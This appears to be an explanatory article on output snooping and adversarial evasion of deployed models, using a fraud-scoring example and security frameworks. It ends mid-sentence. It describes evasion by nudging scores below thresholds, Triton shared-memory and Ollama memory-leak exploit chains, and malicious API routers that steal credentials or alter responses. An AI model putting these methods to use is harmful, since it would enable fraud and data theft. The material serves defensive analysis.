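# Output Snooping and Adversarial Evasion of Deployed Predictive Models

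## What happens to a prediction between the input and the person who acts on it?

Output snooping and adversarial evasion are attacks on machine-learning models already in use. In output snooping, an outsider reads another party's predictions or infers them from traces such as the size of a message. In evasion, an attacker shapes an input so that the model misjudges it. Neither attack changes the model. They occur at different points between the input and the decision that follows.

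A predictive model learns from past examples to predict the answer for a new case. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) distinguishes a training stage, when an algorithm fits the model to data, from a deployment stage, when the model is applied to new cases whose answers are not yet known. A model that chooses its answer from a fixed set of labels, such as a spam filter or most malware detectors, is called a classifier. In March 2025, NIST reported that most industrial AI applications were still predictive rather than generative systems such as chatbots. A company that offers a predictive model to others usually runs it as an inference service, where users submit inputs through an interface and receive predictions.

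Suppose a bank sends every card payment to an outside fraud-scoring service. The service returns a label, "fraud" or "legitimate", and a score between 0 and 1. The bank blocks any payment with a score above a threshold of 0.5. A thief with stolen card details tries to buy a €900 laptop from an online shop.

### From the checkout to the log

*SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), a survey of machine-learning security, describes a general pipeline for deployed models. A system collects an input, converts it to digital form, runs the model on it, and passes the output to a user or another system that acts on it. For the laptop purchase, the shop's checkout collects the card number, amount, time and delivery address, most of which the thief chose.

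The bank's computer then adds the cardholder's history. *Credit card fraud detection system*, a chapter of the online textbook Fraud Detection Handbook, lists average spending, the number of purchases that day and the place of the previous purchase as typical additions. Together with the payment details, these make up the feature vector, the list of values the model uses. The thief cannot change the existing history, but every purchase that goes through becomes part of it.

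The bank's computer, called the client, opens an encrypted connection to the service and sends the payment's features over networks that may belong to neither party. A machine called a gateway accepts the request and forwards it to the servers that run the model. Encryption often ends at the gateway, in which case whoever controls that machine can read both the payment's features and the prediction.

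The model turns the features into a score. In *ARMS* (2020), a paper on managing the rules of fraud-detection systems, the score is typically the probability of fraud given the features:

ŷ = P(y = 1 | x)

Here x is the feature vector, and y is 1 for a fraud and 0 for a genuine payment. If the laptop gets 0.9, which is above 0.5, the service adds the label "fraud" and sends its response back the way the request came. Such responses are short. The samples in Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, the payment company's guide to its Radar fraud service, have a handful of fields. One blocked payment has a risk score of 92 on a scale that ends at 99, the risk level "highest" and the type "blocked". An ordinary payment has a score of 23, the level "normal" and the type "authorized".

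A program at the bank receives the model's score before any person does, and it may well apply further rules. In the system that *ARMS* describes, rules can use the payment's features as well as its score. They end in "accept", "alert" or "decline", and priorities settle conflicts between them. A bank could therefore send every very large purchase to a human analyst, whatever the model's score. According to *FAA Framework* (2025), a paper on automating fraud investigations, real alert systems also routinely pick random transactions for manual review regardless of their risk score, so a fraudulent payment that fools the model can still reach an analyst.

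Analysts see the suspicious payments and their scores in a case-management tool. They phone the cardholder and record a verdict, which is later used as a training label. The Fraud Detection Handbook adds that analysts can check only a few alerts a day, and may ignore further ones when too many are false.

The final step is logging the prediction. Stripe, for example, attaches the outcome of its risk evaluation to each payment, and a business's staff can look it up on a dashboard or search for all payments at a given risk level. By this point the prediction about one laptop exists in the service's response, in the bank's records and on an analyst's screen. Papernot (2018) argues in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* that access control has to cover a model's predictions as well as the model itself. This matters in practice because there are several copies to protect,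 and a snooper who can open the dashboard doesn't need to intercept network traffic.

Systems differ in whether the model scores a payment before or after it is approved. The bank in the example consults the model before approving a payment, and Stripe also scores payments in real time. In the Handbook's design, simple fixed rules decide within milliseconds whether to authorise a payment, and the model scores it only after the bank has authorised it. An alarm then comes too late to stop the laptop purchase, but the bank can still block the card. A thief who evades the model under this design can keep buying with the same card, and those later purchases may be worth more than the first.

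### Scores, thresholds and mistakes

Worldline, another payment company, tells merchants to read its scores as percentages, so a score of 90 means a 90% chance of fraud. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Threshold-based metrics* requires only that riskier payments get higher scores. Either way, the bank must choose a threshold above which it labels a payment as fraud, and it can then make two kinds of mistake. It can label a genuine payment as fraud, which is a false positive, or label a fraud as legitimate, which is a false negative.

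Two ratios summarise these mistakes. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, and recall is the share of frauds that raise an alarm. If TP, FP and FN stand for the numbers of true positives (frauds that the service catches), false positives and false negatives, then:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

The Handbook works through a batch of ten payments that fits the bank well. Two are frauds, with scores of 0.9 and 0.35. Eight are genuine: two score 0.45 and 0.4, and the other six score 0.2 or below. The laptop can stand for the fraud that scored 0.9.

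| Threshold | Frauds caught | Genuine payments blocked | Precision | Recall | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 8 | undefined | 0% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 8 | 100% | 50% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 8 | 50% | 100% | 80% |

With the threshold at 1, the service catches no fraud but still classifies eight in ten payments correctly, so plain accuracy is close to useless here. Accuracy is far more misleading in real payment traffic, because fraud is so rare. The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025), in a joint report with the European Central Bank, put fraud at about 0.002% of the value of transactions in the European Economic Area in 2024. A service that called every transaction legitimate would have been correct for about 99.998% of that value, while €4.2 billion went to fraudsters.

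Precision is also lower when fraud is rare. If 100 of 100,000 payments are fraudulent, a service that catches 80 of them and wrongly flags just 1% of the genuine payments will raise 999 false alarms. Its precision is 80 out of 1,079, or about 7%. A bank that automatically blocked every flagged payment would stop about twelve genuine payments for each fraudulent one. For that reason, the Handbook recommends high precision when blocking is automatic, and high recall when people check the alarms first and can dismiss the false ones.

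For an attacker, the threshold matters more than the score. Papernot and colleagues point out that an intrusion detector may raise an alarm only when its confidence exceeds a set level, so an attacker can change the system's response just by lowering that confidence. The thief only needs to get the laptop's score down to 0.49, not make it look innocent. By default, Stripe blocks payments that score 75 or higher, which it classes as high risk, and allows those from 65 up to 75, which it classes as elevated risk. A fraudulent payment that would have scored 92 therefore goes through by default if the attacker lowers its score by 18 points, to 74.

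The blocking threshold can change, however, so a thief who worked it out last week may have the wrong number today. Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls* explains that the company is retiring the standard rule that blocks on this score, in favour of settings that rely on separate models. Businesses can choose stricter or looser settings, and an optional control blocks additional risky payments while an account is under fraud pressure, then relaxes again.

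### What encryption covers

The connection between the bank and the service will normally use TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic. Rescorla's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, the current text of the standard, sets out the protections TLS should provide even against an attacker who controls the entire network. The server always proves its identity, so the bank knows it is talking to the scoring service; proof of the client's identity is optional. Only the two endpoints can read the data, and they can detect any alteration, so an intruder cannot change "fraud" to "legitimate" unnoticed.

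TLS does not hide the length of the predictions it carries, and it has no specific defence against an observer who studies lengths and timing. Applications can add padding to disguise the length, but they have to choose to do so. Rescorla notes that analysing lengths and timing is particularly easy when there are few possible messages to tell apart, and a service that answers either "fraud" or "legitimate" has only two.

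The other limit is that TLS protects the answer only as the service sent it. If the model has misjudged the payment, the wrong answer still arrives encrypted and intact, from a server with a valid certificate. The bank wants prediction integrity, which means that the prediction it acts on is the model's own, arrives unaltered, and is right about the input. TLS secures only the second condition, and only as far as the connection reaches. The first condition can fail even without an attacker. For a small subset of payments, Stripe deliberately modifies the risk score it reports, in order to measure its models and gather data for new ones. The business then receives an authentic message from Stripe containing a score that the model did not produce.

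The third condition is the hardest to meet. Papernot observes that people expect correct predictions on inputs whose integrity nobody has verified. A classifier must choose one of its existing labels, even for a case unlike anything in its training data, and the usual design includes no check on the input before it reaches the model.

### Two attackers, two positions

The first attacker is an on-path observer, who watches traffic between the bank and the service without sending or changing anything. This might be an employee of a network operator, or anyone who has broken into a router along the way. The observer can read the service's answers if they are unencrypted, but under TLS sees only encrypted packets with their sizes and times. Papernot and colleagues mention a similar attacker in their intrusion-detection example, an eavesdropper who has only a capture of the network traffic, and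 rank this attacker below an insider with access to the model. If an observer learns that a bank has just flagged a particular customer as a suspected fraudster, that breaches the customer's privacy and may also tip off a criminal.

The second attacker is the thief at the checkout, who looks like an ordinary customer to the bank. Encryption does not stop this attack, because the crafted payment arrives through the same channel as everyone else's, and the bank itself encrypts it and passes it on. The thief's effort goes into choosing what to buy, where, when and for how much.

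Research papers often assume that the attacker sees more of the model's output than the thief does. *Security and Privacy Considerations for Machine Learning Models* (Sehatbakhsh, Daw and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the attacker is a user of the service's own interface, who submits inputs and gets back labels, possibly with a confidence value for every label. In the bank example, that user is the bank. The thief learns only whether the payment went through, and cannot be sure that the model caused a refusal, since a fixed rule or an empty account would have the same effect. Results that assume direct access to the interface therefore may not apply at the checkout.

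Attacks are usually called white-box or black-box depending on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, as NIST defines it, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data and the model's architecture. NIST concedes that this is a very strong assumption, made mainly to test a system against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model and can at most send it inputs and see the outputs. NIST calls attacks with partial knowledge gray-box, but Papernot and colleagues call an attack white-box if the attacker has some information about the model or its training data. A former employee of the scoring company who remembers which features the model uses, but not its parameters, would be a gray-box attacker in NIST's terms.

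Papernot thinks a bank gains little security by keeping its model secret. An insider may leak the model, or somebody may reverse-engineer a device that contains a copy. Even without a copy, an attacker who can query the service can use its answers to train a surrogate, an imitation of the model on which to prepare attacks. To do this, the attacker must choose the inputs and see the outputs. The thief can choose inputs, but each one requires a real payment attempt, and the thief sees almost nothing of the output. The observer on the network may recover many outputs, but they are for other people's payments, whose contents TLS hides.

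## Why do security frameworks put snooping and evasion in different classes?

Security frameworks sort attacks by the system property they break, because the property indicates the remedy. Output snooping breaks confidentiality because someone learns a prediction they had no right to see. Evasion breaks integrity, in the sense that the model gives a wrong answer that suits the attacker. The frameworks broadly agree on this split, but they don't all define "confidentiality" and "integrity" the same way, and some have no specific entry for snooping on predictions.

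### The six STRIDE threats

Software engineers use STRIDE as a checklist of what could go wrong with a design. Kohnfelder and Garg set it out for Microsoft's software in *The threats to our products* (1999). The letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

In the bank example, spoofing would be a machine posing as the fraud-scoring service. Tampering would be an unauthorised change to the score, either in the bank's records or on its way there. Repudiation would occur if the scoring company could deny having returned a score and the bank could not prove otherwise. Information disclosure would be someone reading the score without permission, and denial of service would be someone making the service unusable. Elevation of privilege would be an ordinary user gaining, say, an administrator's rights.

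Kohnfelder and Garg list "data snooping" under information disclosure, along with sniffing unencrypted packets. They separate it from spoofing because the snooper gets the information directly, without posing as a legitimate user. A fraud score sent to the bank is a data flow between two programs, and Microsoft advises engineers to check any such flow for tampering, information disclosure and denial of service.

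Evasion is harder to classify. A thief who uses a stolen card is spoofing the cardholder whether or not the thief also fools the model. To fool the model, the thief might choose a cheaper laptop or buy it at an hour when the cardholder usually shops. Neither involves a false server, an altered record or a stolen administrator account, and every program works as written. Kohnfelder and Garg had operating systems and office software in mind, not programs that learn their rules from examples and can be wrong without any fault in the code.

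### The same properties, redefined for machine learning

Each STRIDE threat violates a security property. *STRIDE-AI* (Mauri and Damiani, 2021) keeps the six pairs of threat and property but redefines the properties for machine learning. The table compares its definitions with the general ones in Microsoft's *Threat Modeling*.

| Threat | Property it breaks | General meaning | Meaning in STRIDE-AI |
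|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authenticity | The system establishes who its users are | The model verifiably produced the output |
| Tampering | Integrity | Only the right people change data, and only in the right ways | No unauthorised third party changes or adds to the information a model uses or generates |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Users cannot deny what they did | Nobody can deny that the model produced its output |
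| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Only the intended people can see the data | Using the model reveals nothing except its input and output |
| Denial of service | Availability | The system is ready when needed and works acceptably | The model's outputs are useful and clearly different from random noise |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | The system explicitly allows or denies users access | Only authorised parties can submit inputs and receive the outputs |

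Confidentiality changes the most. In the general sense, a fraud score is confidential if only the bank and the scoring company can see it. Mauri and Damiani are concerned with something else, namely what a model gives away about its training data. Suppose the scoring company trained its model, F, on a set of past payments, f, and one of those payments, e, was a cardholder's hotel bill. Now replace the hotel bill with a random payment, r, and train a second model, F′, on the changed set:

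f′ = f − {e} + {r}

F is confidential if someone who watches it run can infer no more about the hotel bill than they could from watching F′. Some models fail this test by design. A nearest-neighbour model, for example, labels a new case by looking up the most similar training example, so the company has to deploy the whole training set with it.

This definition is sensible for the hotel bill but doesn't cover the laptop case. A snooper who reads today's score of 0.9 has learned the model's output, which the definition expressly exempts.

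### Eavesdropping in the STRIDE-AI table

Mauri and Damiani then list seven kinds of machine-learning data, with the threats and known attacks for each. They assign spoofing, tampering, denial of service and elevation of privilege to predictions, which they call "inferences". They don't assign information disclosure to inferences, even though eavesdropping is the only known attack they list for them. They do assign it to raw data and to the test cases that engineers hold back to check a model in use.

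The omission is odder still in view of the survey they cite for the attack. Kailkhura, Nadendla and Varshney (2015), in *Distributed Inference in the Presence of Eavesdroppers*, treat eavesdropping as a breach of confidentiality throughout. Their subject is networks of sensors, such as radars, rather than prediction services. Each sensor compresses what it observes into a short message and sends it to a central computer, which combines the messages and decides, for instance, whether an aircraft is present. An eavesdropper who picks up the messages can try to reach the same decision. One way to design such a network is to solve this problem:

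maximise Ω_C subject to Ω_E ≤ α

Here Ω_C measures the central computer's performance, Ω_E measures the best possible eavesdropper's performance, and α is the most leakage the designer will tolerate. Secrecy is perfect when the intercepted messages carry no information about whether the aircraft is there. This kind of confidentiality concerns the individual case, which is also what matters to a bank customer whose fraud score leaks.

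One could defend the STRIDE-AI table by treating snooping as a breach of authorisation. If only authorised parties may receive a model's outputs, an eavesdropper breaks that rule, and the table lists the corresponding threat, elevation of privilege, in its row for inferences. The wording of the definition supports this reading.

Mauri and Damiani's case study counts against it. They apply the method to a solar-power company whose equipment sends readings to a separate platform, where a model predicts failures and returns its predictions to the company. They assign authorisation to predictions in batches but not to streamed predictions, which an eavesdropper on the network could read just as well. They treat raw sensor data the same way. This suggests they were thinking of access to stored files, although they do assign authorisation to one stream, which carries training and validation data.

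The reading also requires a broader meaning of elevation of privilege than Kohnfelder and Garg's. They used the term for gaining enough access to compromise or destroy an entire system, whereas someone who copies packets on a network gains no new rights over the scoring service. They list a server that hands out data without checking permissions under information disclosure, though they count missing checks in the security subsystem itself as a route to elevation of privilege.

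A more likely explanation is Mauri and Damiani's method, which starts from the ways each kind of data can fail to do its job. They hold that a prediction fails when it conveys little useful information. A stolen copy leaves the original prediction as useful as before, so this kind of analysis would tend to miss the theft. They don't give this explanation themselves. Whatever the reason, an engineer who uses the table should add information disclosure to the row for predictions.

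The longer version, *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (Mauri and Damiani, 2022), keeps that row unchanged and adds one for deployed models. The new row lists all six threats and includes evasion among the attacks, but it doesn't match attacks to threats. A related attack, stealthily modifying raw data to get a chosen response from a deployed model, appears under raw data, where tampering is not among the threats. STRIDE-AI therefore doesn't clearly assign evasion to a threat either.

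### How Microsoft, NIST, OWASP and MITRE classify the attacks

Microsoft's own guidance on machine learning is more definite about evasion. In *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) describe "adversarial perturbation", in which an attacker stealthily modifies a query to get a desired response from a deployed model. They call this a breach of input integrity that impairs the model's ability to classify but does not necessarily result in an access violation or an elevation of privilege.

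They then compare four variants with conventional attacks. They liken the two in which the attacker obtains a particular wrong label to remote elevation of privilege, and rate them critical. They liken the other two, random misclassification and a reduction in the model's confidence, to a temporary denial of service, and rate them important. A thief who gets the laptop's score down from 0.9 to 0.49 has reduced the model's confidence and also changed the label from "fraud" to "legitimate", so a reviewer could defend either rating.

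Marshall and colleagues justify the comparison with elevation of privilege by saying that the attacker "is now in control of your model". That is an overstatement, because the thief has gained only one approval and perhaps some idea of how to get another. The comparison does convey how serious the attack is, since an outsider has made the bank do something that only the bank should decide to do. It is less helpful for choosing a remedy, because the usual response to elevation of privilege is to tighten permissions, and the thief has used only the permissions that every customer has.

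*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the NIST taxonomy, divides attacks on predictive systems into availability breakdown, integrity violation and privacy compromise. Evasion is an integrity violation because it makes the system perform badly at its intended task and produce predictions that serve the attacker's purpose. The definition depends on this effect, so an attack can violate integrity even if no one has altered a file or a message.

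Snooping on predictions has no entry under privacy compromise. The four attacks listed for predictive systems all target the training data or the model. The general definition, an unintended leak of restricted or proprietary information from the system, is broad enough to include a customer's fraud score, and the separate list for generative systems includes information leaked from user interactions. But Vassilev and colleagues also name six capabilities an attacker might use, such as controlling the data a deployed model receives or querying the model, and watching someone else's traffic is not one of them. They explain that attacks on the platforms that host AI systems belong in conventional cybersecurity taxonomies, which is reasonable as long as someone at the bank also uses one of those taxonomies.

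The Machine Learning Security Top Ten, one of the lists published by the non-profit software security foundation OWASP, separates input manipulation, which includes evasion, from output integrity attacks, in which someone changes a prediction after the model has produced it. Both kinds of attack give the model's user, such as a bank, a wrong answer. Neither category covers snooping, in which someone only reads the model's output.

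OWASP also runs the AI Exchange, a larger, continuously updated guide. The threat matrix in its *AI Security Overview* lists evasion under the integrity of model behaviour. The matrix has confidentiality rows for training data, the model and the model's input, but not for its output. The named controls have a similar gap, since one covers the integrity of both input and output, but the corresponding control for confidentiality mentions only input. A leaked prediction would have to go under the catch-all row for generic runtime threats, which covers the confidentiality, integrity and availability of any asset. The Exchange's stated scope is threats specific to AI, and it leaves the rest to other resources.

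MITRE ATLAS, a knowledge base run by the American research organisation MITRE, instead documents attackers' tactics and techniques. As Mauri and Damiani described it in 2022, it draws on real incidents, demonstrations by security teams and academic research. Because it follows an attacker's actions step by step, it can include attacks in which reading an output is only the preparation. Mauri and Damiani argue that their approach makes it easier for an analyst to see which property a failure violates. The two approaches can complement each other, and there is good reason to use both for an attack that begins with a leak and ends in evasion.

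### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to a list of attacks that includes both inputs designed to make a model err ("adversarial examples" or "model evasion") and "confidentiality attacks". The Act does not define confidentiality attacks, so it is unclear whether the term covers intercepting a prediction or only extracting training data and models.

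These duties do not apply yet. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, says an amendment has moved the start date for the Act's rules on high-risk systems, including Article 15. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. VdA, another law firm, gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems embedded in products. The bank in the example may not have to comply even then, because Annex III's entry on creditworthiness excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

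### Three senses of prediction integrity

Much of the disagreement between the frameworks comes from the word "integrity". Suppose the laptop purchase deserves a score of 0.9, but the bank receives 0.1. An impostor's server may have answered in place of the scoring service. Or the service may have computed 0.9, and someone controlling the gateway may have changed the number before it reached the bank. The thief may also have shaped the purchase so that the genuine model computed 0.1, which reached the bank unchanged.

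The bank sees the same number in every case, but a different condition of prediction integrity fails each time. With the impostor, the prediction did not come from the right model, so it lacks what Mauri and Damiani call authenticity. With the gateway, the prediction was altered on its way to the bank, which is a failure of integrity in the ordinary STRIDE sense. (The next section covers such alterations.) With the thief, the prediction is wrong about the input. Vassilev and colleagues and the OWASP AI Exchange mean this kind of failure when they call evasion an attack on integrity.

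Correctness fits awkwardly into STRIDE-AI. In their 2022 version, Mauri and Damiani explain that availability requires outputs that reflect the model's intended purpose, with an essentially correct boundary between its classes. By that standard, a model that thieves can easily fool has poor availability, even if it answers every query within milliseconds. Marshall and colleagues locate the failure in the input instead, but this is awkward too, because the thief submits their own laptop order and hasn't altered anyone else's input.

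These distinctions affect the choice of remedy. If the service signs each response where the model runs, the bank can check the signature to rule out both the impostor and the dishonest gateway. Like TLS, though, a signature does not protect against the thief's 0.1.

Correctness is also the only one of the three conditions that routinely fails without an attack. In the batch of ten payments from the previous section, one fraud scored 0.35 and went through at a threshold of 0.5, although nobody had tried to fool the model. Vassilev and colleagues include only deliberate interference in their taxonomy, not ordinary errors like this one. But a bank that finds a missed fraud usually can't tell from the score alone whether it was an evasion or an ordinary mistake.

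### Is reading a prediction only a breach of confidentiality?

The argument for keeping snooping separate from every kind of integrity is simple. If an on-path observer reads the score of 0.9, the right model has still computed it, the bank still receives it unaltered, and it is still correct about the laptop. The bank blocks the payment as it would have anyway, so reading the score harms only confidentiality.

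The usual reply is that reading can prepare a further attack. Kailkhura and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that learns of a radar network's decisions and adapts its behaviour to stay invisible. Kohnfelder and Garg give an older example, an eavesdropper who reads an unencrypted password and then uses it to impersonate its owner. Likewise, someone who can both read and change the traffic could use the scores to choose which responses to alter.

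This reply is right about the danger, but it doesn't show that reading is itself an attack on integrity. The radar network's decisions remain correct until the aircraft changes course. If it never does, the only loss is of confidentiality. In a similar case, an attacker steals a model, experiments on it and then presents a crafted input to the deployed system. The OWASP AI Exchange sensibly treats this as several threats in sequence rather than one mixed threat.

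In the radar example, the aircraft's pilot can read the radar's decisions and also controls what it observes, so each leaked decision is feedback on the pilot's own behaviour. At the bank, these abilities are split between the observer, who can read the predictions, and the thief, who controls some of the model's inputs. Leaked predictions would help a thief most if they concerned the thief's own attempts, or if the payment details leaked too. A later section covers how much they help in practice.

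Snooping can also do harm when no attack follows. Kailkhura and colleagues distinguish malicious eavesdroppers from merely selfish ones, such as radio users who listen in on a network to learn which channels are free, then use them without contributing their share. A cardholder is harmed as soon as a stranger learns that the bank suspects them of fraud.

Protecting confidentiality can even reduce correctness. In one defence in the survey, the sensors flip some of their messages at random so that an eavesdropper cannot trust what they intercept. If the central computer has only the flip rate, and no record of which messages the sensors flipped, its own decisions get worse too. Encryption avoids this loss of correctness.

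The table compares the two threats as they would arise at the bank. A snooper who copies packets in transit may leave no record at the bank or the scoring service, but one who opens a dashboard may appear in its access log. Evasion always leaves the crafted payment in the bank's records, but the payment looks like an ordinary purchase. Marshall and colleagues warn that an attacker who prepares offline may leave no visible trail of trial queries.

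| | Output snooping | Evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's position | Between the service and the bank, or near a stored copy of the prediction | At the checkout, among ordinary customers |
| Access needed | Readable traffic or records; under TLS, the sizes and times of messages | Control over part of the input; knowledge of the model or its answers helps |
| Property broken | Confidentiality of the prediction | Integrity, in the sense of being correct about the input |
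| Victim | The cardholder whose score leaks, and the bank whose suspicions become known | Whoever bears the loss from the wrong decision: the bank, the shop or the cardholder |
| Trace left | Possibly none on the network; perhaps a log entry if the snooper opens stored records | A payment and a score on file, both of which may look normal |
| Type of remedy | Encryption, access control, and padding to disguise message lengths | Models that are harder to fool, checks on inputs, limits on queries, and human review |

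## How are predictions read or changed where encryption is missing or ends?

TLS protects one connection at a time, and a prediction may cross several connections before anyone acts on it. The prediction is readable on any machine that ends one connection and opens the next, as the gateway in the bank example often does. It is also readable on the server that runs the model and in any database that stores the result. Some services don't encrypt their network traffic.

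Most measurements from 2025 and 2026 cover servers for large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chatbots, rather than fraud classifiers. Researchers can find LLM servers easily because many people run the same few programs on the same default ports. The results still matter for predictive models because the weak points are in networks and serving software, and an LLM that outputs "fraud" or "legitimate" is being used as a classifier. The measurements don't show how often banks make the same mistakes.

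### Servers without encryption or passwords

Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, searched an index of internet-connected machines for 15 programs for running LLMs or building on them. By 20 April 2025 they had found 320,102 publicly reachable services. Of these, 129,811 (just over 40%) accepted plain HTTP, which is unencrypted. Anyone who controls a router between such a service and its user can read the answers, and Hou and colleagues warn that attackers could also tamper with them.

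The total probably overstates how many predictions are at risk, because it counts services rather than traffic and includes 24,531 installations of Jupyter Notebook, a general programming tool. Many servers are also short-lived. In *Silent Brothers*, the security research group SentinelLABS tracked public servers running Ollama, a popular program for running LLMs on one's own hardware. It recorded 175,108 servers in 130 countries over 293 days, but 36% turned up only once. The 13% that turned up more than 100 times accounted for nearly 76% of all sightings. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, so most of the servers' owners had presumably changed a setting.

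A missing password is a separate fault from missing encryption. *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*, Marr's 2026 report for the security company Intruder, describes sending the word "Hello" to more than 5,000 public Ollama servers. About 31% answered without requiring credentials. This lets a stranger use somebody else's computer, but to read other people's predictions, the stranger needs a position on the network, a flaw that leaks the server's memory, or access to stored conversations.

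### Gateways and third-party routers

A company that runs its own gateway usually has it decrypt traffic for purposes such as checking credentials and distributing work. NVIDIA, whose Triton program serves many kinds of models, recommends this arrangement in its *Secure Deployment Considerations*. The advice is sound, but it means that every prediction passes through one machine.

A third-party router puts an outside company in the gateway's place. It forwards the user's requests to a model provider and returns the answers. Users choose routers for lower prices, easier payment or access to models that are unavailable in their region. As Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, the router ends the user's TLS session and opens a separate one to the provider. The router's operator can therefore read everything even when both connections are encrypted, and the user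 cannot tell whether an answer is the provider's own. According to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026), people have downloaded one free template for building routers 1.25 million times, though this does not show how many people use it.

Some operators abuse this access. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 28 paid routers and 400 free ones. They planted cloud-service credentials in their own traffic as bait, and 17 routers used them. Another router took cryptocurrency after reading a private key. Nine routers (about 2% of the sample), one paid and eight free, inserted malicious code into the answers they returned. The sample came partly from online marketplaces and public communities, so it may not represent the routers that large companies use.

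Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, looked for similar behaviour in 20 commercial relays (another name for such routers). They screened 3,332 answers to ordinary coding and setup questions and confirmed no malicious insertions. This is compatible with the results of Liu and colleagues, who found two routers that attacked only under certain conditions, which a harmless test question may never meet. Wu and colleagues also excluded relays that accept only cryptocurrency or lack an English interface.

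The researchers found other discrepancies by asking factual questions that the official model answered correctly and several cheaper models got wrong, then comparing each relay's accuracy with the official service's. Nine of the 20 relays differed noticeably for at least one model. Seven of these were among the ten cheap relays, and two were among the ten that charged the official price or more. A relay might have substituted a cheaper model, but hidden instructions, different settings or stored answers could produce the same result. When the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, the result had changed for seven of 35 relay-and-model pairs, so one check is weak evidence either way.

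### Links behind the gateway

A large inference service may spread its work over many machines, and developers often leave the links between them unencrypted for speed or convenience. *Security*, part of the documentation for the widely used LLM server vLLM, describes all communication between machines as "insecure by default" and tells operators to put the machines on an isolated network. The documentation for Vespa, a search and model-serving system, similarly warns that anyone with network access to a self-hosted installation can read and write data by default.

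Isolation fails if someone connects the machines to the internet by mistake. In *ShadowMQ*, the security company Oligo reported thousands of internet-facing connection points that used ZeroMQ, a messaging library, without encryption. Some clearly belonged to production inference servers. Oligo also found that several serving programs unpacked incoming ZeroMQ messages with pickle, a Python tool that can run code hidden in the data, so someone who could send such a program a message could take over the server.

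The flaw appeared in software from Meta, NVIDIA and others, largely because developers had copied code from one project to another. One affected file in SGLang, another LLM server, begins with the words "Adapted from vLLM".

### Server memory and the Triton flaws

Programs on a server often exchange inputs and outputs through shared memory. Network encryption does not protect this data. *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* (2025), by the security company Wiz, describes how an outsider without a password could reach shared memory in Triton.

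An attacker could first send an oversized request. In affected versions, the error message included the full name of a private memory area belonging to Triton's Python backend, which runs models written in Python. Triton also lets clients name a memory area for inputs and outputs, to avoid sending large amounts of data over the network, but it did not check whether that area belonged to the client. The attacker could therefore register the leaked name and send ordinary-looking inference requests that read from or wrote to the private area.

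The attacker could then take control of the whole server by corrupting data in that area. Wiz lists intercepted data and manipulated predictions among the possible consequences, but does not report an attack by anyone else. Wiz's *CVE-2025-23319*, the entry for the flaw that gave the chain its name, lists a severity of 8.1 out of 10, with a high impact on both confidentiality and integrity.

NVIDIA released the fix, version 25.07, on 4 August 2025, less than three months after Wiz reported the problem. TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Triton Vulnerabilities Could Let Attackers Hijack AI Inference Servers* reported that the same update repaired 14 other flaws. In September the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE listed another flaw, CVE-2025-23329 (2025), which also involved an attacker finding and accessing the Python backend's shared memory. Only versions 25.08 and later are safe from it.

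A memory flaw may also let an attacker read predictions without being able to change them. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) describes one in Ollama that an attacker can exploit with three requests and no password. The attacker uploads a model file whose stated size is far larger than its actual size. When Ollama converts the file, it reads past the end of the file into neighbouring memory and copies what is there into the new model. That memory may hold other users' questions and conversation history. The attacker then tells Ollama to upload the new model to a server the attacker chooses. In May 2026, Cyera estimated that about 300,000 Ollama servers were on the public internet, but it did not say how many leaked real conversations.

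### Stored predictions

Predictions stay readable in logs long after the connection has closed. Marr found chatbots that let any visitor browse earlier conversations. One history, probably from a company, was about old business software, and others contained many private sexual chats. Ollama does not store messages directly, so the exposure came from the chat programs built around the models.

Default settings seem to matter a great deal. In Marr's scan, 24 of more than 12,000 public installations of Open WebUI, a chat interface, lacked a login (about 0.2%), compared with 1,652 of more than 5,200 for Ollama. Both samples came from the same search for website names, such as those beginning with "ai" or "llm", so they are roughly comparable, though neither covers the whole internet.

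An exposed log could be worse for the bank than an exposed connection. A snooper on the network has to be watching when the laptop payment arrives, but someone who opens the log can look up months of fraud scores and the customers they concern.

### From reading a prediction to changing it

Several of these positions allow writing as well as reading. A router relays each answer, so its operator can replace it. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* treats replacing the whole response as the simplest form of output manipulation. Marr also found more than 90 open installations of platforms for building AI agents, in sectors including government and finance, where a visitor could have changed the workflows or poisoned the responses. Other positions allow only copying, such as a passive tap on a cable, a read-only login or the Ollama memory leak.

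Suppose the thief has an accomplice who controls the bank's gateway. The scoring service returns "fraud" with a score of 0.9, and the accomplice changes the response to "legitimate" and 0.1. A filter that looks for malicious code would miss the change, because the altered response is still valid and contains only an ordinary label and number. This fits the description of OWASP's output integrity attack in Security Boulevard's *Reviewing the OWASP Machine Learning Top 10 Risks* (2023).

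The model is untouched, and so are its measured results. In the earlier batch of ten payments, with a threshold of 0.5, the model labels nine correctly and catches one of the two frauds. If the accomplice flips that one alarm, the bank receives eight correct labels and catches no fraud:

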